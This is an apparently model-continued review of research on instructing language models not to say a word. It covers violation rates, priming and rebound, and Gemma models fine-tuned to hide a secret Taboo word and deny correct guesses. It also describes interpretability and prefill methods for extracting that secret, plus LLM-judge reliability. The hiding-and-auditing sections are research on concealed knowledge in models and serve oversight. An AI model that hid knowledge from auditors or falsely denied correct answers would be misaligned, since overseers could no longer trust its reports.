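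## Laboratory tests of the instruction "do not say this word"

In Taboo, a model must write a useful description while avoiding several words. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, reduced the task to one question, one forbidden word and a one-word answer. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model now several generations old. Because its weights are public, Rana could also examine what happened inside the model when it avoided the word and when it didn't.

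The first version of the paper had errors in the statistics, the prompts and the tests of the model's internal workings. Rana reran every experiment for a corrected version, whose figures replace the old ones.

### Semantic pressure

Rana assembled 2,500 prompts, each with one natural answer. They include idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts ("The capital of France is ___"), common-sense questions and some surreal sentences. As a check, another language model had to arrive at the same answer without seeing it. Qwen then answered each prompt under two conditions. In one, it was asked only for a single English word. In the other, it was also told not to use the target word, such as "Paris", anywhere in its answer.

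For each prompt with the ban in place, Rana sampled 16 replies (40,000 in all) and generated one greedy reply. A reply was a violation if it contained the target as a whole word, so "paris" counted but "Parisian" did not.

Semantic pressure, P₀, is the probability that the model would give the target word as its answer if nothing forbade it. Rana calculated it from the prompts without the ban:

P₀ = Σ P(v) · P(end | v),

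where v runs over the ways of writing the word, with and without capitals or a leading space. P(v) is the probability of that spelling, and P(end | v) is the probability that the word then ends instead of growing into a longer one.

The higher the pressure, the more often the model broke the rule. Rana fitted this curve to the 40,000 replies:

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

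At P₀ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.67 and the predicted violation rate is about 6%. At P₀ = 0.5 it is −1.57, which gives 17%, and at P₀ = 0.9 it is −0.47, which gives 39%. The table compares the curve with the observed rates.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Replies with the forbidden word | Curve at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 10.7% |
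| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 26.5% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 38.6% |

The curve fits averages well but predicts individual prompts poorly. For 438 of the 903 prompts with the highest pressure, the greedy reply contained the forbidden word. The ban had lowered the word's probability by an average of only 0.19 on those prompts, compared with 0.90, or nearly all of it, on the rest. A predicted rate of 39% therefore mostly reflects a mixture of prompts on which the ban works almost perfectly and prompts on which it hardly works.

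By the same figures, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of about 0.56 across all the high-pressure prompts. At the lowest pressure, the probability fell by 0.02 for the 942 prompts on which the model obeyed and rose by 0.41 for the 62 on which it failed, an average rise of less than one percentage point. The ban was most useful for the words that the model was most likely to say, even though those words also had the most violations. Rana's subtitle, "Why Negative Constraints Backfire", fits only the unlikely words, for which the ban slightly raised the probability on average.

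### Ten replies instead of one

If the chance of a violation is p in each of n independent replies, the chance of at least one over a whole game is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At P₀ = 0.1, the curve gives p = 0.0645. By the formula, a model that kept the rule in about 94% of its replies would lose about 49% of ten-reply games.

This calculation assumes that each reply answers a different question with a pressure of 0.1, that the model obeys the instruction as often in conversation as it did in Rana's test, and that one reply doesn't affect the next. Asking the same question ten times would probably produce a lower figure, because a model that answers a question correctly once is likely to do so again. A conversation that keeps returning to the same topic could produce a higher one.

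An opponent can also choose questions with higher pressure. By Rana's curve, one question at P₀ = 0.9 carries about as much risk as seven at P₀ = 0.1. Replacing one of the ten questions with one at P₀ = 0.9 raises the chance of a violation from 49% to 66%. An attacker in adversarial Taboo does the same by steering the conversation towards bananas. However, Rana's experiment had no attacker and tests controllability rather than robustness.

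### Where the ban fails inside the model

Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana first estimated what probability the forbidden word would have if the model had to answer straight after each layer, a technique that researchers call the logit lens. Up to layer 21, the probability was close to zero with or without the ban. It then rose steeply. For high-pressure words without the ban, it reached 0.93 or 0.94 by the last layer, whether or not the model would go on to obey when given the ban. With the ban, it ended at 0.86 when the model failed and 0.22 when it obeyed. (The 0.22 overstates the remaining risk, because this method follows only the word's first token, which other words can share.)

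Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes the current position on its own. Rana calculated how much each part added to the forbidden word's raw score. In the late layers the feed-forward networks raised the score, and in the last few of them attention lowered it. At layer 27, for high-pressure words under the ban, the contributions were:

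| Outcome | Feed-forward network | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Model said the word | +12.4 | −0.8 |

When the model failed, the push towards the word was stronger and the push away from it was weaker. The difference in the feed-forward network was about seven times as large as the difference in attention. Some difference was inevitable, because all the layers' contributions add up to the word's final score, and a greedy reply contains the word only if that score is high. The analysis is useful for showing where the difference arises.

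To test for cause and effect, Rana used activation patching, which copies a model's internal numbers from one run into another. On 250 prompts, Rana ran the model with the ban but replaced one layer's output, at the point where the answer begins, with that layer's output from the run without the ban. If the forbidden word then became more likely, the ban was already suppressing it by that layer.

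Before layer 18, the replacement made almost no difference, since later layers could still draw on the instruction elsewhere in the prompt. When the model had obeyed, replacing the output of any layer up to 25 raised the word's probability by at most 0.07. The rise was 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. Layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing its output reproduces the answer the model gives without the ban, and that figure adds no new evidence. But the jump between layers 25 and 26 suggests that the last two layers apply most of the suppression.

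Where the model had failed, the replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15 at layer 24, so the ban had evidently been raising it. But Rana drew the failures for this test equally from the five pressure ranges, so low-pressure failures made up a fifth of them, compared with a tenth of all failures. This makes the ban look more counterproductive than it was in the full experiment.

### Why attention to the word does not predict failure

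Rana found that the model attended more to the forbidden word, such as "Paris", than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and in 92.6% of the cases in which it obeyed. Greater attention to the forbidden word therefore does not by itself explain the failures. The first version of the paper did not compare failures with successes.

A model needs information about the forbidden word to avoid it, so attention to the word can be part of obeying. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence for this from an earlier one-word test. It gave Meta's Llama-2 models facts to complete while forbidding either the right answer or an irrelevant word. The attention part of each layer in these models is made up of separate units called attention heads. The ten heads that did most to suppress the right answer gave an average of 19.6% of their attention to the forbidden word, compared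 with 0.9% for the other heads.

Wang and colleagues found that forbidding the right answer cut the odds of Llama-2 giving it by an average factor of more than a thousand, enough to lower a probability of 95% to less than 2%. This looks much better than Qwen's results, but Llama-2 had a different prompt, which called it "an obedient assistant", and a large average reduction can still leave many individual failures.

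About 35 of the 1,057 components in the smallest Llama-2 model were enough to reproduce the whole effect. The number was almost the same in the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, which is some evidence that larger models don't necessarily suppress words differently. The components worked by rough rules that could misfire and suppress a word that wasn't forbidden. When the prompt forbade the word "floor", the smallest model correctly placed the Golden Gate Bridge in California with a probability of 96.3%. When the researchers also described the model as an assistant "from California", the probability fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

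### How often naming the word makes it more likely

Priming here means that naming a word in order to forbid it makes the model more likely to say it. Rana tested for this by comparing the word's probability with and without the ban. The ban raised the probability in 170 of 624 failures (27.2%) and about 240 of 1,876 successes (12.8%). Priming therefore occurs, but it explains only a minority of failures, and the model usually avoided the word even when the ban had made it more likely.

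In another 39.9% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough. In the remaining 32.9%, the probability changed little. The 27.2% figure may be too high, because it includes any rise, however small. A rise from 0.97 to 0.98 would be more accurately described as no effect.

Priming looks strongest at low pressure, where the word's probability rose by an average of 0.41 in failures. Rana's claim that the definition of failure cannot account for this change of direction seems too strong. A word that starts below 0.2 usually has to become more likely before it can be the model's first choice, so almost any low-pressure failure will show a rise. Better evidence for priming is that such failures happened at all, on 62 of 1,004 prompts.

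Rana suggests not naming the word, for instance by writing "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris", but did not test this. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) gives the advice some support, though its task is quite different from a word ban. It studies models that write out reasoning for an answer they already have. Telling them not to reveal the answer tied their reasoning more closely to it, whereas giving them a plan for the structure of the reasoning reduced the problem. Rewording wouldn't help with the larger group of failures in which the ban has an effect but is too weak.

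### Rebound after a distraction

People told not to think of a white bear may think of it more, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for this effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They built 5,000 prompts from templates. A typical prompt asks for a text about farm animals, forbids the word "sheep", and then continues with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. This text could be related to the topic, such as a passage on cows and pigs, grammatical filler, or repetition.

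The researchers didn't have the models write replies. They measured the probability of the forbidden word coming next, and compared it with its average after the longest distractions:

Δ = log₂ P(word | distraction of length ℓ) − average log₂ P(word | longest 5% of distractions).

A positive Δ counts as rebound, and a Δ of 1 means the word is twice as likely as after the longest distractions.

Eight of the models showed clear rebound straight after the ban, while gpt-oss-20b showed almost none. Rebound was generally strongest with distractions related to the topic and weakest with repetition. The Δ for gpt-oss-20b was on average 10.7 lower than that for Bloom-560M, a much smaller model. Llama 3 8B, which is trained to follow instructions, was 4.8 below Bloom, but so was Pythia 410M, so neither size nor training neatly explains the pattern.

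Mann and colleagues say that rebound intensifies with longer distractions. This is hard to reconcile with their measure, which compares every result with the result for the longest distractions and so must return to about zero at that length. In the eight models with clear rebound, measured rebound had fallen to half its peak before the distractions reached the 25th percentile of length.

Most of the effect also has a simpler explanation. Language models tend to repeat recent words, so "sheep" might be just as likely after "Here is a sentence about sheep", and might also become less likely as more text follows. Showing that the ban itself backfires requires a comparison with a prompt that has no ban. The researchers define a score that makes this comparison, but their main results use Δ. Rana's measure also makes it, and finds that the ban usually lowers the word's probability or leaves it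 about the same.

The two studies agree that naming a word can make a model more likely to say it, and that some parts of a model suppress the word while others promote it. Mann and colleagues disabled the attention heads of Llama 3 8B one at a time and found that 29.7% suppressed forbidden words and 26.7% promoted them, though 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound.

They disagree about where this happens. Mann and colleagues found the strongest promoting heads in layers 12 to 17 of 32, while Rana found the difference between success and failure in the last six layers of 28. Both could be right, because disabling a head, as Mann and colleagues did, also changes what later layers do with its output, whereas Rana's scores count only what each layer adds directly to the answer. The two studies also used different models, and Mann and colleagues did not examine the feed-forward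 networks, where Rana found the larger difference.

### Whether a forbidden word stays active

A model might avoid a word in its reply and still represent it internally. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal numbers whether a text involved a concept such as a knife or a white bear. The probes' scores were high when the prompt asked for the concept, somewhat lower when the prompt forbade it, and much lower when the prompt didn't mention it.

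Ramnauth and Scassellati did not generally find ironic rebound in the full sense, which would require a concept to be more active when forbidden than when requested. A concept should also be easier to detect when the prompt mentions it, since the probes read the model's representation of the prompt itself. The same objection applies to their test of indirect bans. The probes still detected the bear when models were told not to allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", but the prompt contained that description.

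Their results for actual replies are more relevant to word games. They report that the ban reduced explicit mentions to zero, from 10.0% when the prompt neither requested nor forbade the concept. But they had excluded replies that broke the ban, leaving 375 of 408. If the 33 missing replies were all violations, the true rate was 8.1%, barely below the rate without a ban. This would fit Rana's finding that a ban has little net effect on a word the model is unlikely to say.

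They also argue that a forbidden concept still influences replies that avoid the word. Replies written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than replies to prompts that didn't mention it. The increase was 0.012, compared with 0.120 when the prompt asked for the concept. But replies written under a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, were even closer to the concept, so the small increase is poor evidence that the forbidden word influenced the replies.

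Larger models show a similar ordering. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine Claude models from Anthropic, up to Opus 4.1. Each had to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Every model represented the word less strongly when told not to think about it than when told to, but still above the normal level. Whether this is deliberate control is disputed. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also fixed the text that models produced, to rule out effects of the wording, and found no such control.

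### Larger models and models that reason

The best evidence on word bans in larger models comes from long conversations. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models investigate a simulated computer fault under eight style rules, including one never to use the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, each model had to write a detailed report. The table shows how often four models followed two of the rules, based on 30 trials per figure.

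| Model | No "however", turn 5 | No "however", turn 25 | No bullet points, turn 5 | No bullet points, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 20% |
| Nemotron 120B | 100% | 97% | 77% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 100% | 100% | 60% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Compliance with the ban on "however" stayed at or above 90% at every length tested, including in a second set of trials with about 10,000 tokens of extra material in the prompt. This conflicts with Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay over a conversation while requirements persist.

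Semantic pressure offers a better explanation. A model writing an incident report will use bullet points by default, but it can easily omit "however" or replace it with "but". Gamage did not count how often the models used bullet points or "however" when no rule forbade them, so this remains a guess. A 90% compliance rate would also not be safe in a game, since even a model that complies in 97% of replies has about a 26% chance of breaking the rule at least once in ten independent replies.

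Reasoning before answering probably helps with word bans, as the Taboo results for gpt-oss-20b suggest. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that reasoning helped models follow precise rules about words and characters, such as using a rare letter a set number of times. But reasoning also led them to add explanations or translations that broke other rules, and to use commas when told not to. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) warns that a model's overall score for following instructions can hide a decline on particular rules. A developer who turns reasoning on should therefore test the word ban separately.

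Companies also forbid words in everyday products. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards, as an unintended result of training. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the system prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding app, told the model never to talk about them unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction names the words it forbids, which Rana advises against. Neither account gives a violation rate, so it is unclear whether naming the words did any harm.

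### How far the one-word test carries

Rana's percentages probably don't apply to current chatbots. They come from one small model, and the one-word format makes the instruction unusually hard to follow. If "Paris" is the right answer and the model may write only one word, it has to give a wrong or odd reply to obey. In conversation it could write "the city on the Seine" or explain that it cannot say the name. Rana also chose the prompts to cover the whole range of pressure, so high-pressure prompts are much more common in the test than in most conversations.

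The test takes a single measurement at the start of a reply, so it can miss risks in longer replies. The forbidden word can appear anywhere in a paragraph, and the pressure to use it changes with every token.

The general finding that words are harder to keep out when they fit the context is more likely to carry over than the specific numbers. A ban that works in casual conversation may therefore fail when a user asks directly for the forbidden word. A developer without access to a model's internal probabilities can estimate how likely the model is to use the word by removing the ban, sampling replies to realistic questions and counting how often the word appears. The questions that produce the word most often are the ones to test with the ban in place.

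## Models trained never to say one word

Ramnauth and Scassellati's probes could detect a forbidden concept simply because the prompt mentioned it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training the ban into the model. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, to act as the clue-giver in Taboo. Each copy has its own secret word, such as "dance" or "smile", and gives hints about it without saying it. The word is in neither the prompt nor the training data, so a trace of it inside the model can't come from the prompt.

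### How a model learns a word it never sees

A more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the training conversations. In each one, an assistant gives hints about a secret word, and a user asks for another hint or guesses wrongly. The researchers checked that the word never appeared. To predict the hints well, Gemma has to infer what they have in common. In a later version of the training data, the hints for "gold" mention Olympic victory, wedding rings and alchemists who dreamed of making it from lead.

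Every guess in the training data is wrong, so the assistant rejects them all. The researchers wanted this habit to carry over to correct guesses, so that a user could not find the word by trying candidates one at a time. A Taboo model may therefore go beyond withholding the word and tell a user that a correct guess is wrong, whereas an ordinary clue-giver would confirm it.

Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their words by passing their hints to another model, Gemma 3 12B, and having it guess. To check that the models kept the words out of their replies, they asked for the word outright, had Gemini 2.5 Pro devise craftier requests, and wrote the opening of the model's reply so that it only had to finish the sentence. The table shows how often each of these methods found the word, as well as the results for two methods that examine the model's internals.

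| Method | Models whose word it found in ten attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking outright | 0% | 0% |
| Craftier requests | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the reply, before any game | 15% | 2.0% |
| Starting the reply, after three turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35.0% |
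| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35% | 12.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55% | 35.0% |

The trained ban held up well against every kind of request, but it failed more than half the time when the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply after a few turns of play. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, though users of an ordinary chatbot usually can't.

### Reading the word inside the model

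The logit lens, which Rana also used, follows a word's probability from layer to layer. In one example, the model wrote a hint without ever using the word "smile", but the probability of "smile" still peaked at around layers 30 to 37, often at words such as "a" and "the". Cywiński and colleagues therefore used the probabilities at layer 32. They averaged each word's probability over the whole reply, discarded the words the model had written, and took the highest-ranking ones left.

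The peak disappears before the model writes anything. The last layers have to select the next word of the hint, so any other word would fade there even without a ban. The disappearance alone doesn't show the late suppression that Rana found.

The sparse autoencoder is the same kind of tool that Candussio and colleagues used for steering, but here the researchers used it only to read the model's internal signals. It splits the signals at layer 32 into about 16,000 features, from which the researchers picked those that were most active across the reply.

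The logit lens had up to 50 guesses per model to reach its 75%, five words from each of ten replies. With one guess per reply, it found the word 16.5% of the time, while a model that just read the hints found it 54.5% of the time. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight, because a model that was hiding a goal would not give clues to it. That is reasonable, but their first study then shows only that the word can be read inside the model, not that looking inside works better than reading the replies.

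### A stricter test

In their follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues address that gap. They retrained the Taboo models for three words, "gold", "moon" and "flag", with 300 hint-giving conversations and 150 examples of refusing to reveal the word, and mixed in about ten times as much unrelated chat.

In a more direct test of whether the models had learned their secret words, each model had to think of any word and give one clear hint, and GPT-4 scored how well the hint fitted the model's secret word. The trained models scored about as well as the original Gemma did with the word in its prompt. Without the word in its prompt, the original Gemma scored close to chance.

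A small auditing model, Gemma 3 4B, then had one guess at each secret. It saw a single request and reply, with or without readings from inside the model. For the sparse autoencoder, the researchers ranked features by

score(f) = average activation of f × log(1/d),

where d is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. This pushes down features that respond to almost everything. As a control, they gave the auditor the same kinds of readings from the original Gemma.

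| Readings given to the auditor | After a request for a hint | After a request for a hint, readings from the original Gemma | After a demand for the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 42.1% | 1.1% |
| Logit lens | 84.0% | 19.4% | 4.1% |
| Words closest to the internal signal | 85.1% | 29.9% | 2.8% |
| Autoencoder features, as words | 84.7% | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Autoencoder features, as descriptions | 62.4% | 19.0% | 1.4% |

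When the model was giving a hint, readings from inside the trained models doubled the auditor's success, while readings from the original Gemma reduced it. The original Gemma served as a control because a hint about alchemists and lead could make any model represent "gold". If the hint alone explained the improvement, readings from the original Gemma would have helped too.

The last column covers cases where someone demanded the word. The model usually refused, and the readings barely helped. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse without using the secret at all. The word seems to be active mainly when the model needs it for a hint.

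The Taboo models are therefore a clear example of how a word can shape a model's replies without appearing in them. A text search of the replies would show that the model obeys the rule never to say the word, but not that every hint depends on it.

Methods that question the model did little better after a demand for the word. When the auditor started the model's reply for it, the auditor succeeded 4.3% of the time. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation, where the habit of secrecy might not apply, raised this to 7.2%, the best result for Taboo. Showing the model many examples of assistants revealing secrets, or adding random noise to its internal signals, achieved almost nothing. But the first two methods succeeded more than 95% of the time on two other kinds of secret, a coded instruction and the user's gender.

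Cywiński and colleagues attribute the difference to training that strongly suppresses one particular English word. They succeeded notably more often when they also asked for the word in another language. Like constrained decoding, the trained ban therefore does not cover translations.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what the training changed. Researchers have tried several versions of this in 2026, and the original Taboo models have become a common test for such tools. (*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) lists 20 of them, from "ship" to "blue".)

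The simplest version needs only the scores that the two models give to possible next words. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text and calculate, for each word w,

Δ(w) = s_tuned(w) − s_original(w),

where s is the raw score. They then count how often each word is among those whose scores rose most. For the model hiding "smile", the list included "selfies", "photographers", "emojis" and "photos", although the web text had nothing to do with the game. The secret word itself was not in the top 20, presumably because the training had suppressed it. An auditor would have had a good idea of the topic but could easily have guessed "camera".

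Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead compares internal signals in 21 Taboo models. A program takes the signals at layer 32 one at a time, adding each to an earlier example's region if it is close enough to that example and starting a new region if not. It reads signals only at the two formatting markers that open each of the model's turns, before the model starts its next hint. Rumbelow then ran the original Gemma on the same transcripts and kept the regions that only the fine-tuned model had entered. Each region's label consists of the vocabulary words closest to its average signal.

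In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the top four words for at least one of these regions, and in 12 it came first. For "book" and "song" the labels were related words, such as "novels" and "musicians". For "rock" and "salt" the method found nothing useful, even at six other layers.

Luck can't explain this. No model had more than 121 regions, and Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, so the secret word would rarely reach a top four by chance. But Rumbelow chose the best region for each model by looking for the secret word, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A rule that checked only the two regions the fine-tuned model favoured most, compared with the original, found the word in a top four for 13 models. Even then, the auditor would have up to eight words to choose from. When another model had to guess the word, seeing the labels helped it with "gold", "smile" and "moon" but made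 it worse at "chair" and "flag". For "flag", it often guessed "banner".

A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's internal signal in sentences instead of lists of words. One network writes the description, and a second tries to rebuild the signal from that description alone. The two are trained to make the rebuilt signal accurate, so the description has to be informative. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied such networks to the difference between a Taboo model's signal and the original model's. The study used new Taboo models built on four systems, from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.3 70B, with 20 secret words each.

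The secret word appeared in the descriptions for most of the models, most reliably at the system prompt and the formatting markers before the user's message. An auditor could often find the word without asking the model anything or letting it write a reply. But "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" also appeared in descriptions of models with different secrets, so finding either word is weak evidence that it is the secret. An auditor who didn't compare several models could easily have mistaken "book" for a real finding.

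Blasi Núñez and colleagues also trained the describing network further, with a bonus for naming the secret words of six models. The share of descriptions that named the right word for seven models not seen in training rose from 9.2% to 35.8% with Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% with Gemma 3 12B. The Qwen network rarely named another model's secret word, so it had not simply learned to mention more nouns.

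### An auditing model that learns to overlook the word

Another approach is to train a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about a second model's internal signals. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested oracles on Taboo versions of Qwen3 8B with five secret words. Some versions gave hints, and others had learned to refuse requests for the secret. An oracle trained only on the original Qwen named the exact word 93% of the time when the first group gave hints, but it did worse with the models that refused.

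For willing models trained only on Taboo, oracles did worse when they were trained on the signals of the model they were going to audit. Averaged over several kinds of request, the oracle trained on the original Qwen found the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a Taboo model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on one with the same secret. Simple classifiers could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to report it. These oracles probably learned to ignore the secret because it was present in all their training examples, whatever the right answer was.

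The oracles had thus ended up much like the Taboo models, representing a word internally but not saying it. An auditor should be wary when such a tool reports nothing, and should first test it on models whose secrets are known.

### Are these models unusually easy to read?

The main objection to all this work is that the Taboo models were trained very narrowly. If every training example concerns the same word, a model can improve its predictions by keeping that word slightly active all the time. Doing the same with a secret would not improve the predictions of a model that learned it during broad training.

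Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 narrowly trained models, including six Taboo models. They took the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and calculated the average difference at each position j,

δ_j = average of (h_tuned,j − h_original,j),

where h is the model's signal at its middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the training, yet when the researchers translated these differences into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to it, depending on the model. An auditing agent with these readings worked out the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with ten times as many questions. (Taboo was an exception, because those models openly invite people to play.) Models with broad chat training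 showed little or no trace.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting. When they removed it from three models trained on false facts, all three predicted their training material less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the trace, even at one part to ten. With equal amounts, their agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well.

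Cywiński and colleagues accept the objection, which is why they added unrelated chat when training their second set of models. They say the models in an earlier draft had made the internal methods "unrealistically effective". That casts doubt on the success rates in their first study. It probably affects Rumbelow's results too, since most of the 21 words are not among the three for which Cywiński and colleagues retrained models.

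The objection is strongest when a method finds the word in text where the model has no use for it, such as the formatting markers before a user's message or random web text. If "smile" leaves a trace there, the most likely cause is a constant bias from narrow training. Mixing in other training data doesn't remove every such trace. In models trained on false facts about cake baking, Kocher and colleagues still found relevant words when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as cake text. They did not repeat this test with Taboo.

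The results from hints are much more reliable. Cywiński and colleagues retrained their models with far more unrelated data than Minder and colleagues needed to remove most of the trace, and the auditor's success still doubled. Half of Bersia and Gaintseva's models were trained on an equal mix of Taboo and ordinary chat. Since the 93% is an average over both halves, the oracle must have found the word at least 86% of the time in the mixed ones. A secret word can therefore be read while a model is using it, even without the constant trace.

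A hint-giving model is a favourable case, though, because every hint depends on the secret word. A customer-service chatbot trained not to name a competitor would probably not represent the name until a customer raised a related subject. An auditor who looked inside at any other time might find as little as Cywiński and colleagues did when their models refused to answer. They also warn that their models learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning. A secret that emerged over several stages of training might be more spread out inside the model, and harder to read even while the model was using it.

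## How the referee decides, and how often it is wrong

A referee in a word game may have to check whether a player said a forbidden word and, in games such as War of Words, judge who played better. A program can check for the word by searching the text, and its mistakes come mostly from the rule for what counts as a match. A language model, called an LLM judge, usually judges the quality of play, and its mistakes are harder to spot.

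### Checking whether a player said the word

Suppose the forbidden word is "banana". A program can look for it as a separate word or, as TextArena does, for the same letters anywhere in the text. It can also reduce each word of the reply to its stem or dictionary form and compare that with "banana". Or a language model can read the rule and the reply and decide whether the reply breaks the rule. The table applies all four methods to replies that a defender might give. The last column is an estimate of what a capable model would decide.

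| Reply | Separate word | Letters anywhere | Stem or dictionary form | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Have a banana." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I like bananas." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if plurals count |
| "Prueba un plátano." (Spanish) | No | No | No | Depends on the rule |
| "The bananaquit is a small bird." | No | Yes | No | Depends on the rule |
| "My instructions forbid the word 'banana'." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the rule |
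| "B-a-n-a-n-a" | No | No | No | Probably yes |

Whether the quotation should count depends on the purpose of the ban. A company that wants to keep a competitor's name out of its chatbot's replies would treat it as a violation, but a researcher testing whether an attacker can trick the chatbot would probably call it a refusal. Text searches can't make that distinction, and a language model can make it reliably only if its prompt specifies which reading to use.

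The choice of scoring rule can change a result substantially. Candussio and colleagues counted exact uses of restricted words separately from related forms. When Gemma was told to avoid both, 2.6% of its descriptions contained a restricted word, but 7.2% contained either a restricted word or a related form. Descriptions with only a related form made up about a fifth of Gemma's violations without the instruction and nearly two thirds with it. The second figure rests on only 14 descriptions, but people's spontaneous descriptions showed the same tendency. Players who are trying to obey seem to slip mostly on related forms, which a search for exact words will miss.

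Candussio and colleagues also used the same language software to block words during constrained decoding and to check the results. If the software failed to link a related form to its stem, it would neither block that form nor count it as a violation. The near-zero violation rates for constrained decoding may therefore be slightly too low. A check by a person or a different program would be stronger evidence.

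A language model acting as referee can get even simple cases wrong. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve LLM judges on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check exactly. The judges ranked pairs of answers correctly only 75% to 86% of the time. Comparing two answers is not quite the same task as spotting a banned word, but these are poor results for such checkable rules. It makes more sense to have a program settle the clear cases and pass only the doubtful ones, such as quotations and translations, to a model or a person.

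### Judging who played better

An AI referee picks the better arguer in War of Words, according to TechRadar. The prompt for an LLM judge of this kind usually contains the criteria, both players' messages and a request to name a winner or score each player. A program then reads the verdict and updates the score. If the only criterion is "the better argument", the model's training determines most of what "better" means.

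Yao and colleagues used narrower tools in Adversarial Taboo, where the referee had to check that each message was fluent and relevant. For fluency, they trained GPT-2 further on Reddit conversations and measured each sentence's perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | earlier words)),

where N is the number of tokens. The less predictable the sentence, the higher its perplexity. A sentence passed if its perplexity was below 35, which means that the model gave its tokens a typical probability of more than about 3%. This measures predictability rather than grammar, so a correct but unusual sentence could fail.

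To judge relevance, Yao and colleagues trained a version of BERT to tell real Reddit replies from randomly chosen sentences, and accepted any message that scored above 0.4. This teaches the classifier to reject replies on a completely different subject, but doesn't train it to recognise evasive replies that stay on the subject. A cautious defender would be most likely to use that kind of reply to avoid a word.

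The fluency check may also have favoured DialoGPT, one of the two chatbots. DialoGPT and the referee were built on the same size of GPT-2 and further trained on Reddit, so the referee was likely to score DialoGPT's sentences as fluent. Yao and colleagues give no error rate for either check. They list a more robust judge among the open problems, arguing that a small set of rules cannot cover the variety of natural conversation.

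### How often LLM judges agree with people

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with people on 20 collections of human judgements, more than 70,000 items in all. For judgements that sort items into categories, they used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which the model and the people agree, and p_e is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For ratings on a scale, they measured how closely the model's ranking of the items followed the human one, again with a maximum of 1.

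GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, had an average kappa of 0.28 and an average rank correlation of 0.50. Its kappa was 0.84 on a set of ordinary instruction-following comparisons but −0.24 on a set of safety judgements. On two sets of conversation ratings, which are closer to the referee's task in War of Words, its correlations with people were 0.22 and 0.26. Individual people's ratings correlated at about 0.6 with the combined human ratings, so the difficulty of the task does not explain the model's low correlations. All the models agreed with people more closely when judging human writing than when judging text from other models.

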